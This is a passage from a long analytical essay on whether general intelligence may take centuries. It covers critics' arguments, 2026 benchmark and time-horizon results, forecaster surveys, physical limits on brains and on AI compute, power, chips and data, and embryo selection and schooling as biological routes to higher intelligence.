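2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let a computer do what it does.
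3. So nobody can engineer a general intelligence on a computer.

In what Landgrebe and Smith call a complex system, the parts keep changing how they affect one another, and the whole depends on its surroundings and history. Machine learning finds patterns in a sample of past behaviour, which works only if the sample represents what comes next. They think a complex system is never stable enough for a sample to do this. In a conversation, for instance, each remark can change what both people are trying to achieve.

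They are right that nobody will predict a particular person's next thirty years. But a general intelligence has to act competently, which doesn't require predicting anyone in such detail. A child becomes competent without a mathematical model of her parents. The argument therefore counts more against an exact emulation of someone's brain than against a machine that works in its own way.

In *There Is No General AI* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith also made a testable claim, that machine learning could not be extended to mastery of human dialogue, which they considered necessary for general intelligence. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's imitation game with five-minute text conversations. Judges took GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to adopt a persona, for the human 73% of the time. Five minutes of chat falls well short of what Landgrebe and Smith called dialogue "in its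 full generality", so they can maintain that the real test is still to come. But a reader of the 2019 paper would hardly have expected that result within six years.

If their argument worked, it would prove that computers will never have general intelligence, so it gives no reason to expect success after several centuries.

### Critics who only want a new method

People often cite Yann LeCun to support the view that general intelligence is a long way off. In an interview with the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026, he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He is building an alternative, based on world models, at his own company. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that reaching human level would take at least a decade and probably much more. He agrees with Brooks that current methods won't produce human-level intelligence, but he thinks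 he knows roughly what kind of system will.

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rules out artificial general intelligence in 2026 and 2027 and expects more work on new approaches such as world models. By his own count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct. Neither that record nor LeCun's criticism of language models supports the view that general intelligence will take centuries, because a new method could take five or fifty years.

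### What AI systems did in 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures something these critics say is missing. It gives players small interactive games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

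The 62.7% score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The foundation treats scores from this harness as the like-for-like comparison. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers, so the 37-point gap reflects the different set-ups rather than progress over time. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is a general intelligence. But a rise from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months makes it hard to believe that learning an unfamiliar game needs an idea nobody has had.

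METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. This was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March, it was at least 16 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few longer tasks, and a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%.

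Later readings put the doubling time at about four months. A forty-year career at 1,800 hours a year is 72,000 hours, and getting there from 16 hours takes

$$\log_2 \frac{72{,}000}{16} \approx 12.1 \text{ doublings}$$

or about four years. This is not a forecast. Trends end, sometimes for lack of power or chips, and a model that finishes half of its tasks would get through five in a row only 3% of the time if nobody corrected it. METR's tasks are also mostly software work with clear goals, and most careers aren't. But for those twelve doublings to take 200 years, each would have to take more than 16 years, about fifty times as long as now.

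Research is a harder test because nobody can specify the right answer in advance. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both. Another leading model, tested on one of the papers, produced a similar result. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers may have been strict because they could compare the results with their own work. Still, the result suggests that long time horizons on well-defined tasks overstate how well these systems choose what is worth doing.

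### Memory and hands

Long-term memory is still a weakness of language models. In 2018, Brooks predicted that conversational agents with long-term context would be in use by 2025, a prediction he now judges too optimistic. He thinks such agents will need some kind of memory for events, and probably continuous changes to the model. A hospital can partly make up for the weakness by giving a model written notes on every patient, but the notes contain only what somebody thought to record.

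Physical skill is further behind. Brooks notes that a nine-year-old can climb out of a van, carry a parcel up an unfamiliar flight of steps and put it in a type of drop box she has never seen. As of mid-2026, he knew of no plausible demonstration of a robot doing this. The humanoid robots in company videos mostly dance or perform rehearsed movements on hard floors, and when they handle objects in live demonstrations, a person usually controls them remotely. He thinks walking humanoids are unsafe near people, and none can help a frail patient out of bed. Brooks isn't a neutral judge, because he runs a company that sells a different kind of robot to warehouses, but he has also spent more than thirty years building humanoids.

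Driving is the physical skill at which machines have advanced most, but they still need people's help. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The company had programmed them to treat a dark light as a stop sign, but sometimes to request confirmation from a person first. Too many requests came in at once, and stationary cars blocked busy junctions. Waymo has since changed the software. According to Brooks, the company has remote staff who give stuck cars instructions, others who talk to passengers, and gig workers who shut doors that customers have left open.

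These weaknesses rule out replacing a nurse with a robot in 2026, but it isn't obvious that fixing them would take centuries. Brooks himself predicted in 2018 that dexterous robot hands would be generally available between 2030 and 2040, although he added that the later date was a hope.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of general intelligence differ partly because forecasters define it differently:

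| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
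| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | One system passes a text-based Turing test and a few other set tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | One system passes a harder Turing test, answers expert questions, writes code and assembles a model car | 2032 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median chance of 80% that this agreement will come before 2100. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave a conditional median of 2047. These conditional dates make general intelligence sound closer than the panel thinks. Combining the experts' two medians gives only about

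$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$$

by 2050, which is rough because one can't strictly multiply medians from a panel. The other 20% covers everything from success in 2101 to a ban, a catastrophe or a panel that never agrees. The panel's probability for a wait of two centuries or more must therefore be below 20%. That is enough to say that engineering "may" take centuries, as the four-part claim does, but someone who wants to rely on a long wait needs it to be likely.

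The AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers gives more support to a long timeline. Its respondents put even odds on machines being able to do every occupation by 2116, which leaves half the probability for later dates or never. But they put even odds on machines being able to do every task by 2047, 69 years earlier, and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. In the previous year's survey, the occupation date was 2164. These answers are weak evidence for any date, since they changed by about half a century in a year and by even more between two nearly identical questions.

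Ford's 2018 survey was much smaller. Packt, his publisher, lists 18 guesses, the earliest being 2029, 2036 and 2038 and the latest Brooks's 2200. Five people declined to give one. The average was 2099. Brooks worried that he had skewed it, but without his guess it would still have been about 2093.

People have misjudged progress in both directions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* records a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. It didn't arrive by 2022, an outcome to which the experts had given a 90% chance. In a 2016 poll of fellows of the main American AI society, a quarter of those who replied said that superintelligence, a more demanding goal, would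 never come.

Recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates of progress. In a tournament that the institute held in 2022, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey put the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists at 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The 2026 panel's estimate of roughly 40% by 2050 is nearly twice as high, although the people and the question were different. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. However, AI does best on benchmarks, and few of them test work such as caring for frail patients.

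## What limits the growth of brains, and of artificial systems?

Most of those forecasts stop at the human level. Some supporters of the engineering route expect machines to go far beyond it, usually because machines face different limits. For example, a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, whereas a company can expand a data centre by adding another building. However, making a system larger may not improve it much.

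### Birth

In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn described the obstetrical dilemma. Walking upright favoured a narrow pelvis, but giving birth to large-brained babies required a wide one. In his account, human babies came to be born earlier as a result, with brains less than a third of their adult size. A newborn chimpanzee's brain is about 40% of its adult size.

Holly Dunsworth and colleagues challenged this in 2012, pointing out that human pregnancy lasts about a month longer than expected for a primate of the mother's size. Anna Warrener, a member of the group, later found that women with wider hips use no more energy to walk or run, which removes one supposed disadvantage of a roomier pelvis. Dunsworth proposes instead that birth comes when the fetus is about to need more energy than the mother can supply. Late in pregnancy, a woman burns energy at about twice her resting rate,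 which is close to the most a body can sustain.

In 2019, Caitlin Thurber and colleagues gave some support to the idea that a limit on the mother's energy use sets the date of birth. They measured people running across the United States over several months and found that sustained energy use levels off at about 2.5 times the resting rate. Pregnancy reaches about 2.2 times. Pregnancy therefore seems to come near a ceiling, but that doesn't show that the ceiling determines when birth happens. The pelvis matters too, since obstructed labour still kills thousands of women a year.

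Both explanations are about the newborn's brain, which does most of its growing after birth. The limits they describe restrict the adult brain only indirectly, because a bigger adult brain would need faster growth in childhood or a longer childhood.

### Fuel and wiring

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel compared six species of rodents and primates in 2011 and found that a neuron costs about the same to run in all of them, around 6 kilocalories a day per billion. For a human that makes

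$$86 \times 6 \approx 516 \text{ kcal per day}$$

or 25 watts, a little above the usual figure of 20. With Karina Fonseca-Azevedo, she also calculated that a person living on an ape's raw diet would have to eat for more than nine hours a day to support this many neurons. They concluded that cooking made our brains affordable. For anyone near a supermarket, the fuel for another 86 billion neurons would cost one more meal a day, so food no longer limits the adult brain in rich countries.

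The extra neurons may not help much. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. Among people, a 2015 review of 88 studies found a correlation of only 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ.

Wiring is a harder limit, because signals take time to cross the brain. A signal in a myelinated axon travels at roughly 6 metres a second for each micrometre of the fibre's thickness. The fastest nerves in the body reach about 120 metres a second, but most of the fibres that join the two halves of the brain are less than a micrometre thick. Even in a fibre one micrometre thick, a signal takes about 25 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres.

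Now suppose a brain has $n$ times as many neurons in $n$ times the volume. Distances inside it grow by a factor of $n^{1/3}$. To keep the delays the same, the axons must also be $n^{1/3}$ times as thick. A fibre's volume is proportional to its length times the square of its thickness, so each one takes up $n$ times as much space, and there are $n$ times as many of them:

$$\text{wiring volume} \propto n \times n = n^2$$

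If every neuron kept its long-distance connections, doubling the brain would quadruple the wiring but only double the room in the skull. Real brains limit this growth by keeping most connections local and letting distant regions work more independently. Even so, Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski found that across mammals the white matter, which is mostly axons, grows as the 1.23 power of the grey matter, so twice the grey matter comes with about 2.3 times the white.

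Michel Hofman, a Dutch neuroscientist, used relationships like these to estimate the size at which further brain growth stops helping. In his model, processing capacity peaks at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, roughly two and a half times the present human average. Beyond that, longer delays and bulkier connections reduce capacity by more than the added neurons increase it. The estimate depends heavily on his assumption that the brain keeps its present design, but some peak is hard to avoid if signals stay this slow.

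### One lifetime each

A person spends about twenty years growing up and perhaps forty working, and the oldest person on record died at 122. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors made their breakthroughs rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

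When an expert dies, most of what she knew dies with her. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the synapses of a human brain hold between 59 and 590 terabytes, from 4.7 bits for each of 0.1 to 1 quadrillion synapses. At the ten bits a second that Zheng and Meister give for human behaviour, passing on even the lower amount would take

$$\frac{59 \times 10^{12} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{10 \text{ bits/s}} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{13} \text{ s}$$

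or about 1.5 million years. Teaching works much better than this suggests because the pupil already has a similar brain and a similar experience of the world, and a few words can refer to a great deal of both. But each pupil still has to build the skill again in her own head. Nobody can hand over the feel of finding a vein.

People get round many of these limits by working together. Writing preserves knowledge beyond one lifetime, and a hospital's staff together know more than any one of its doctors. The fairest biological comparison for a data centre is therefore an organisation, though its members can still communicate only as fast as they can talk.

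### What more compute buys

For artificial systems, scaling laws describe the return on size. If developers divide their compute between parameters and data in the best proportion, the Chinchilla formula with Besiroglu's corrected constants gives

$$\text{removable error} \propto C^{-0.178}$$

where $C$ is training compute and the removable error is whatever lies above the formula's fixed minimum. Ten times the compute removes about a third of what is left, and halving it takes about 49 times the compute.

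| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted error (nats) | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 2.14 | 8.5 |
| $10^{24}$ | 1.96 | 7.1 |
| $10^{26}$ | 1.88 | 6.6 |
| $10^{28}$ | 1.85 | 6.3 |
| $10^{30}$ | 1.83 | 6.2 |

Going from $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP cuts the error by 0.18 nats, while going from $10^{28}$ to $10^{30}$ takes a million times as much compute and cuts it by about 0.015 nats.

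This looks like a hopeless investment, but a small change in average error can hide a large change in ability. Most tokens are easy, and a model that gets slightly better on average may have become much better at the few on which an argument or a program depends. Test scores have behaved differently from the error. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, found that each tenfold increase in compute had recently added about 14 percentage points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 19 on a set of competition mathematics problems. That is a steady gain per tenfold increase, so each further gain of the same size still costs ten times as much. (A percentage score also has to flatten as it nears 100.)

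Developers have increased training compute by a factor of four to five every year since 2010. Epoch AI extrapolated this trend to $10^{29}$ FLOP for the largest models by 2030. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency, and concluded that training runs of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. Both figures are at least 200 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

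### Power, chips and money

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts. At 20 watts each, that is enough for

$$\frac{946 \times 10^6}{20} \approx 47 \text{ million brains}$$

although not for their bodies. The power needed for the largest training runs has grown 2.1 times a year and would reach about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power stations generate. Epoch AI thinks developers can probably reach at least several gigawatts by splitting a run between sites and building their own solar or gas generation. It also allows that anything beyond the low gigawatts may prove too hard to organise in time.

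The supply of chips may bind later, for a reason that is easy to miss. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. OpenAI's own computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, partly because it took a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the operating total at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a share of 20% reaches about 80% within five years:

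$$20\% \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^5 \approx 84\%$$

After that they can't grow much faster than the chip factories do.

Memory is much of what those factories have to supply. Epoch AI calculates that spending on components for AI chips rose from about \$22 billion in 2024 to \$52 billion in 2025, and that high-bandwidth memory accounted for roughly \$20 billion of the increase. Shortages already affect people who only run models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% by May 2026.

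Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Its example is Anthropic, which announced a \$50 billion building programme when its revenue was running at less than \$9 billion a year. Most of the money came from lenders, who committed \$34.5 billion for the chips alone. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on \$30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the supported debt and wanted 8.5% on the part without support, so they lent despite seeing a real risk.

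Fourfold growth in compute looks harder to sustain in the longer run. Companies' spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching \$1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of world output. Once the leading developers have taken over most of the existing supply, spending would have to more than double every year to keep up that growth, even after allowing for better chips. Doubling every year from \$1 trillion in 2027 gives \$8 trillion in 2030 and \$128 trillion in 2034, about the size of the present world economy. Epoch AI therefore regards the growth of compute as unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon", for instance because AI makes the economy grow much faster. It doesn't expect progress to stop, since level spending would still add chips every year and each generation is better value.

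### Running out of text

Epoch AI puts the stock of public text written by people at $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ tokens, and training sets have been growing 2.7 times a year. Starting from LeCun's 30 trillion tokens, that growth would use up the stock in

$$\frac{\ln(10^{14} / (3 \times 10^{13}))}{\ln 2.7} \approx 1.2 \text{ years}$$

at the low estimate and about 3.5 years at the high one.

Developers have two main substitutes. Images, audio and video might enlarge the stock of training data tenfold or more, though nobody is sure how much training on them improves a model's other abilities. Models can also generate their own training data. DeepSeek R1 learnt to reason from perhaps tens of millions of tokens of problems with checkable answers, which it turned into trillions of tokens of attempted solutions. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as with a program that must pass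 a set of tests. It's much less clear how to check generated accounts of comforting a dying patient. Epoch AI expects data in general to last until 2030, and specialist data to become more valuable.

### Moving data between chips

Large training runs also face something like Hofman's problem. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, worked out how large a run can get if it has to finish in three months. Nearly all the work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and developers divide each multiplication among many chips. Picture one chip's share as a cube with sides of length $s$. The arithmetic is proportional to the cube's volume, $s^3$, and the data that the chip has to move is proportional to its surface, $s^2$. Therefore

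$$\frac{\text{data moved}}{\text{arithmetic}} \propto \frac{s^2}{s^3} = \frac{1}{s}$$

Spreading the same job over eight times as many chips halves $s$ and doubles the data moved per operation. If the job is split further, eventually the chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

Training a larger model involves more work that can be divided among chips, but some steps have to happen in order. Each layer of the network needs the output of the one before, and each batch of text needs the parameters as corrected after the previous batch. If a three-month run takes 100 million batches, each batch has about 0.08 seconds. Signals have to get through every layer and back in that time, and adding chips doesn't make them travel faster.

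Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that training runs on H100s with ordinary connections start to lose efficiency at about $10^{28}$ FLOP. Specialised high-speed connections raise this to about $10^{30}$. At about $10^{31}$, delays make it impossible to finish a run in three months, however many chips it uses. Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, as they assume, the largest runs would reach $10^{28}$ in 2027 and $10^{31}$ in about 2032.

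Better connections might raise these limits by up to a factor of a hundred. After that, developers would need training methods that tolerate much larger batches, or networks with fewer, wider layers, and both may be hard to achieve. The calculation is theoretical, since testing it would take millions of chips, and it is mostly optimistic because it leaves out some of the data movement. The trend towards training on generated practice data may ease the problem, because that data is easy to generate across distant sites. Epoch AI doesn't regard latency as a clear obstacle before 2030, which is consistent with this calculation if developers buy the faster connections.

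### What digital systems escape

Even with these ceilings, digital systems avoid several limits that no brain can. A new copy of a trained model doesn't have to learn everything again, as a new brain does. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters is a one-terabyte file, which a 400-gigabit-per-second data-centre connection can transfer in 20 seconds. The copy includes even the skills that nobody could put into words, and the file doesn't age. An October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once, or billions based on efficient open models.

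Speed is another advantage of artificial systems. A chip goes through more than a billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires, on average, less than once. A signal takes about 25 milliseconds to cross a brain, and in that time a signal in optical fibre travels about 5,000 kilometres. It is uncertain how much faster this would make a machine think, since one step of thought may take many cycles. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as expecting millions of copies that work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. Both forecasts come from people who expect rapid progress, and the second assumes that algorithms will first become much more efficient.

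A company can also add memory, which a person can't. The brain's 59 terabytes would fill about 200 of the largest chips in Olin-Ammentorp's survey, and data centres have far more chips than that. Using that memory is harder. When Epoch AI gave four models increasingly long texts in September 2026, the delay before the first word of the answer grew with the square of the text's length for two GPT-5.6 models and almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. With ten times as many patient notes, the wait would be about a hundred times as long for the GPT models and about ten times as long for the Claude models.

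Copies of a model can also pool their experience in a way that people can't. During training, each copy processes different text and calculates a change to every parameter. The chips average these changes and every copy applies the average, so each one also learns from the text the others processed.

At present, however, pooling mostly stops when training does. Zador and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that encounters an unusual junction learns nothing from it until the company collects data from the fleet, retrains the system and sends out the new version. They also describe medical image classifiers that perform worse at hospitals with different scanners and patients and can't correct themselves, whereas a doctor would adjust.

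### Experiments, robots and cars

Faster thinking doesn't make cells divide faster or shorten a five-year trial. If a fraction $p$ of a project speeds up by a factor of $s$ and the rest doesn't, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. When half the time goes on laboratory work and the other half becomes 50 times as fast, the project finishes only 1.96 times as fast. Even infinite speed would only double it. Machines could plan better experiments and run more of them at once, which would help more than the formula suggests. Still, Epoch AI expects physical research to advance less than digital research up to 2030, and notes that any drug approved by then is already in development.

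Physical work also requires bodies, which must be manufactured rather than copied like software. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. At that rate they would make a million a year by 2028, but the report warns that the trend starts from a tiny and unusual base. Annual output of robotic arms, a mature product, was 570,000 and has been doubling every eight years.

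An onboard H100 GPU running at full power would drain a humanoid robot's battery of about two kilowatt-hours in less than three hours, even if the robot never moved. The robot could instead use a data centre over a radio link. The delay of a few tens of milliseconds would be no worse than the brain's own, but the connection can fail, and a car that loses it in a tunnel still has to steer. How serious this limit is depends on whether a network that drives like a person would fit in a car, which is disputed, as discussed earlier. Byrnes guesses that a single consumer gaming chip could be enough to train and run a general intelligence at human speed. If so, the small size of onboard computers limits only the methods engineers use now.

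### Do different limits mean higher ones?

An artificial system can be larger, faster and longer-lived than any brain. To conclude that it can also be more intelligent, one has to show that intelligence keeps increasing with size, speed and lifespan. In Hofman's model, for example, a brain of 5,000 cubic centimetres, though larger than ours, would work less well than a smaller one.

The record of scaling so far is good evidence that no limit is close. Epoch AI checked GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the first models known to exceed GPT-4's scale, after newspapers reported in 2024 that progress had stalled, and found their scores broadly where the earlier trend would put them. More compute has also continued to help in the newer kind of training, in which models practise on problems and learn from their own attempts. In chess, the human level was not a barrier, as programs passed the world champion in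 1997 and have kept improving since.

Zador and colleagues grant that scaling may well bring further gains, but argue that it probably won't fix AI's weaknesses in handling the physical world, learning after training, and using energy and data efficiently. They think these weaknesses come from the design, so a larger version will have them too. Their examples are persuasive for robots. A human fingertip has about 240 touch sensors per square centimetre, and more text about omelettes won't teach a machine how an egg feels to hold. The argument is less persuasive for office work, where larger models have often overcome weaknesses shortly after people called them fundamental.

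High scores don't yet mean that a system can do the job. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability. There is even less evidence about performance beyond the human level. Chess has an exact result after every game, so a program can keep improving even when no person is good enough to teach it. For running a hospital or choosing a research question, feedback is slow and people disagree about what counts as success, so it is hard to train a system to outperform the best people or to tell whether anyone has done so.

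## Can the biological route be made faster or its results more capable?

The biological route has two weaknesses for anyone who wants more intelligence soon. It takes about twenty years, and it produces people within the ordinary human range. Companies already sell embryo selection, which is meant to address the second weakness.

### Choosing among embryos

Geneticists compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of adults and estimate how strongly each common genetic variant goes with a higher or lower result. Nearly all the effects are tiny. A polygenic score adds them up for one person, or one embryo. Parents use it as part of in vitro fertilisation (IVF):

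1. A clinic collects eggs from the mother and fertilises them in a dish.
2. Technicians take a few cells, often only five to ten, from the part of each embryo that will become the placenta, and read their DNA.
3. Software calculates a polygenic score for each embryo.
4. The parents choose one, and a doctor transfers it to the womb.

This doesn't alter any embryo's DNA. The gain comes from picking the best of several random draws, so on average it is

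$$\text{gain} = \sigma \times E_n$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score among siblings, in IQ points, and $E_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. $E_5$ is about 1.16 and $E_{10}$ about 1.54. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, and siblings differ by only half the genetic variance of the whole population. If a score explains a share $R^2$ of the variation in IQ, then

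$$\sigma = 15\sqrt{R^2/2}$$

For a score that explains 5%, $\sigma$ is 2.4 points. Choosing the best of five embryos would gain 2.8 points over an average one, and choosing the best of ten would gain 3.6. Each additional embryo adds less, and $E_n$ for a thousand embryos is 3.24, about twice the figure for ten.

Published estimates differ mainly because researchers make different assumptions about how good the score is. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, considered a future in which geneticists could read most of the relevant variation, and used a $\sigma$ of 7.5. They still expected the effects over fifty years to be significant but probably not drastic. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used the much weaker scores available at the time and estimated a gain of about 2.5 points.

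Two American companies now claim larger gains. Herasight advertised a gain of six IQ points from selecting among five embryos in 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, whose author declares a conflict of interest. In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics announced a gap of 14.3 points between the top and bottom of ten embryos. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) notes that the gain over an average embryo is only half that.

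| Estimate | $\sigma$ (IQ points) | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, future score | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Karavani and colleagues, scores of 2019 | about 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Herasight, 2025 | 5.2 | 6 | 7.9 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |

(The formula supplies the values that the sources don't give.)

Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19% of the variation in ability between siblings. Putting that figure into the formula gives the company's advertised gains, but the figure is disputed. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay by a geneticist, uses 14%, from a large study of siblings, as the upper limit for any score of this kind. That would limit the gain to about six points with ten embryos. The essay adds that one person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by eight points on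 average.

Nucleus's figure can exceed that cap because Nucleus corrects for noise in the test. The siblings in its data took a 13-question test, and when people take that test twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.6. If the 14% also comes from short tests, the same correction raises the cap to about 23%, which is above Nucleus's figure. The claim could therefore be right, but nobody has checked it on children born from selected embryos.

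An average gain is also a poor guide to how one child will turn out. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.45, then even on Nucleus's figures the best of ten embryos would grow up to outscore a randomly chosen sibling only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% without selection. Karavani and colleagues ran a similar test with height, which is easier to predict, in 28 large families whose children had already grown up. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child predicted to be tallest was the tallest in seven families and shorter than the family average in five.

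A week before the Nucleus launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal.

Assuming ten embryos is also optimistic. Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026), drawing on The Economist, reports that many couples get only two or three viable embryos per cycle. With three to choose from, selecting by Nucleus's score would add about four IQ points, if the chosen embryo implants. IVF accounts for 2.8% of American births, so if each of those children gained five points, the national average would rise by 0.14 points.

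Britain prohibits selection for such traits, while American law allows it. In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), the ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for US fertility doctors, advises against offering polygenic screening even for disease, and says doctors shouldn't use it for non-medical traits at all. One of its reasons is that selecting for one trait may affect others influenced by the same genes. For example, the variants that go with higher IQ also go with a slightly higher risk of anorexia. Astral Codex Ten replies that parents whose child turns out clever without any selection don't regret the extra risk of anorexia. That seems right for small gains, though less informative about large ones.

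### Many generations in a dish

Large gains would require repeated selection. *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with describing the current version of the idea in 2009. A laboratory would choose the best embryos from several couples, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. It would then choose again. Five rounds of picking the best of ten would add at most

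$$5 \times 7.1 \approx 36 \text{ points} \quad \text{or} \quad 5 \times 11.5 \approx 58 \text{ points}$$

with Nucleus's score or Shulman and Bostrom's. The true gain would be smaller, since each round uses up some of the variation. Scores also become less accurate over the rounds, because many of the variants they count do nothing themselves and merely tend to sit near ones that do. With enough rounds, the method might still produce people beyond the present human range, although nobody has data on what such combinations of genes would do.

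The missing step is making the eggs and sperm. Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues in Japan turned mouse stem cells into eggs that produced healthy pups in 2016. Doing the same with human cells has been much harder. In 2025 a group in Oregon put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and got the eggs to discard half their chromosomes, as eggs normally do. About 9% of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and all of them had abnormal chromosomes. According to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight counts lab-made eggs among its priorities because the number of embryos limits what any score can achieve.

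Editing an embryo's DNA would avoid relying on chance to produce the desired combination of variants. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He had changed one gene, but the changes weren't quite the ones he intended. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. Intelligence involves thousands of variants, and the strongest common ones each add perhaps 0.3 IQ points, so a gain of 15 points would take about 50 correct edits. Researchers often don't know which of several neighbouring variants has the effect, and each cut can damage DNA elsewhere. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly says that editing many genes at once may be "quite a few years away".

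The law is a further obstacle. A 2020 survey found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none that explicitly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications since 2015. Investors are funding the research anyway. Sam Altman, for example, has backed Preventive, a company that works on editing embryos to prevent disease.

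None of this makes a child grow up faster. If each round of selection in the laboratory took six months, five rounds would take two and a half years, followed by nine months of pregnancy and about twenty years of growing up. Without lab-made eggs and sperm, the selected children have to become parents before the next round, so five generations at 25 years each take 125 years.

The delay also slows improvement of the method. Someone who designs a polygenic score in 2026 can't see how well it worked on that year's embryos until the 2040s. By then the children will have grown up in a different environment from the adults whose data went into the score.

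### What schooling adds

Extra schooling raises test results as well, and it works on people who have already been born. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets with over 600,000 participants. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* lists their three main results:

- 5.23 IQ points for starting school a year earlier
- 2.06 points for an extra year of basic education
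- 1.20 points for a year of higher education

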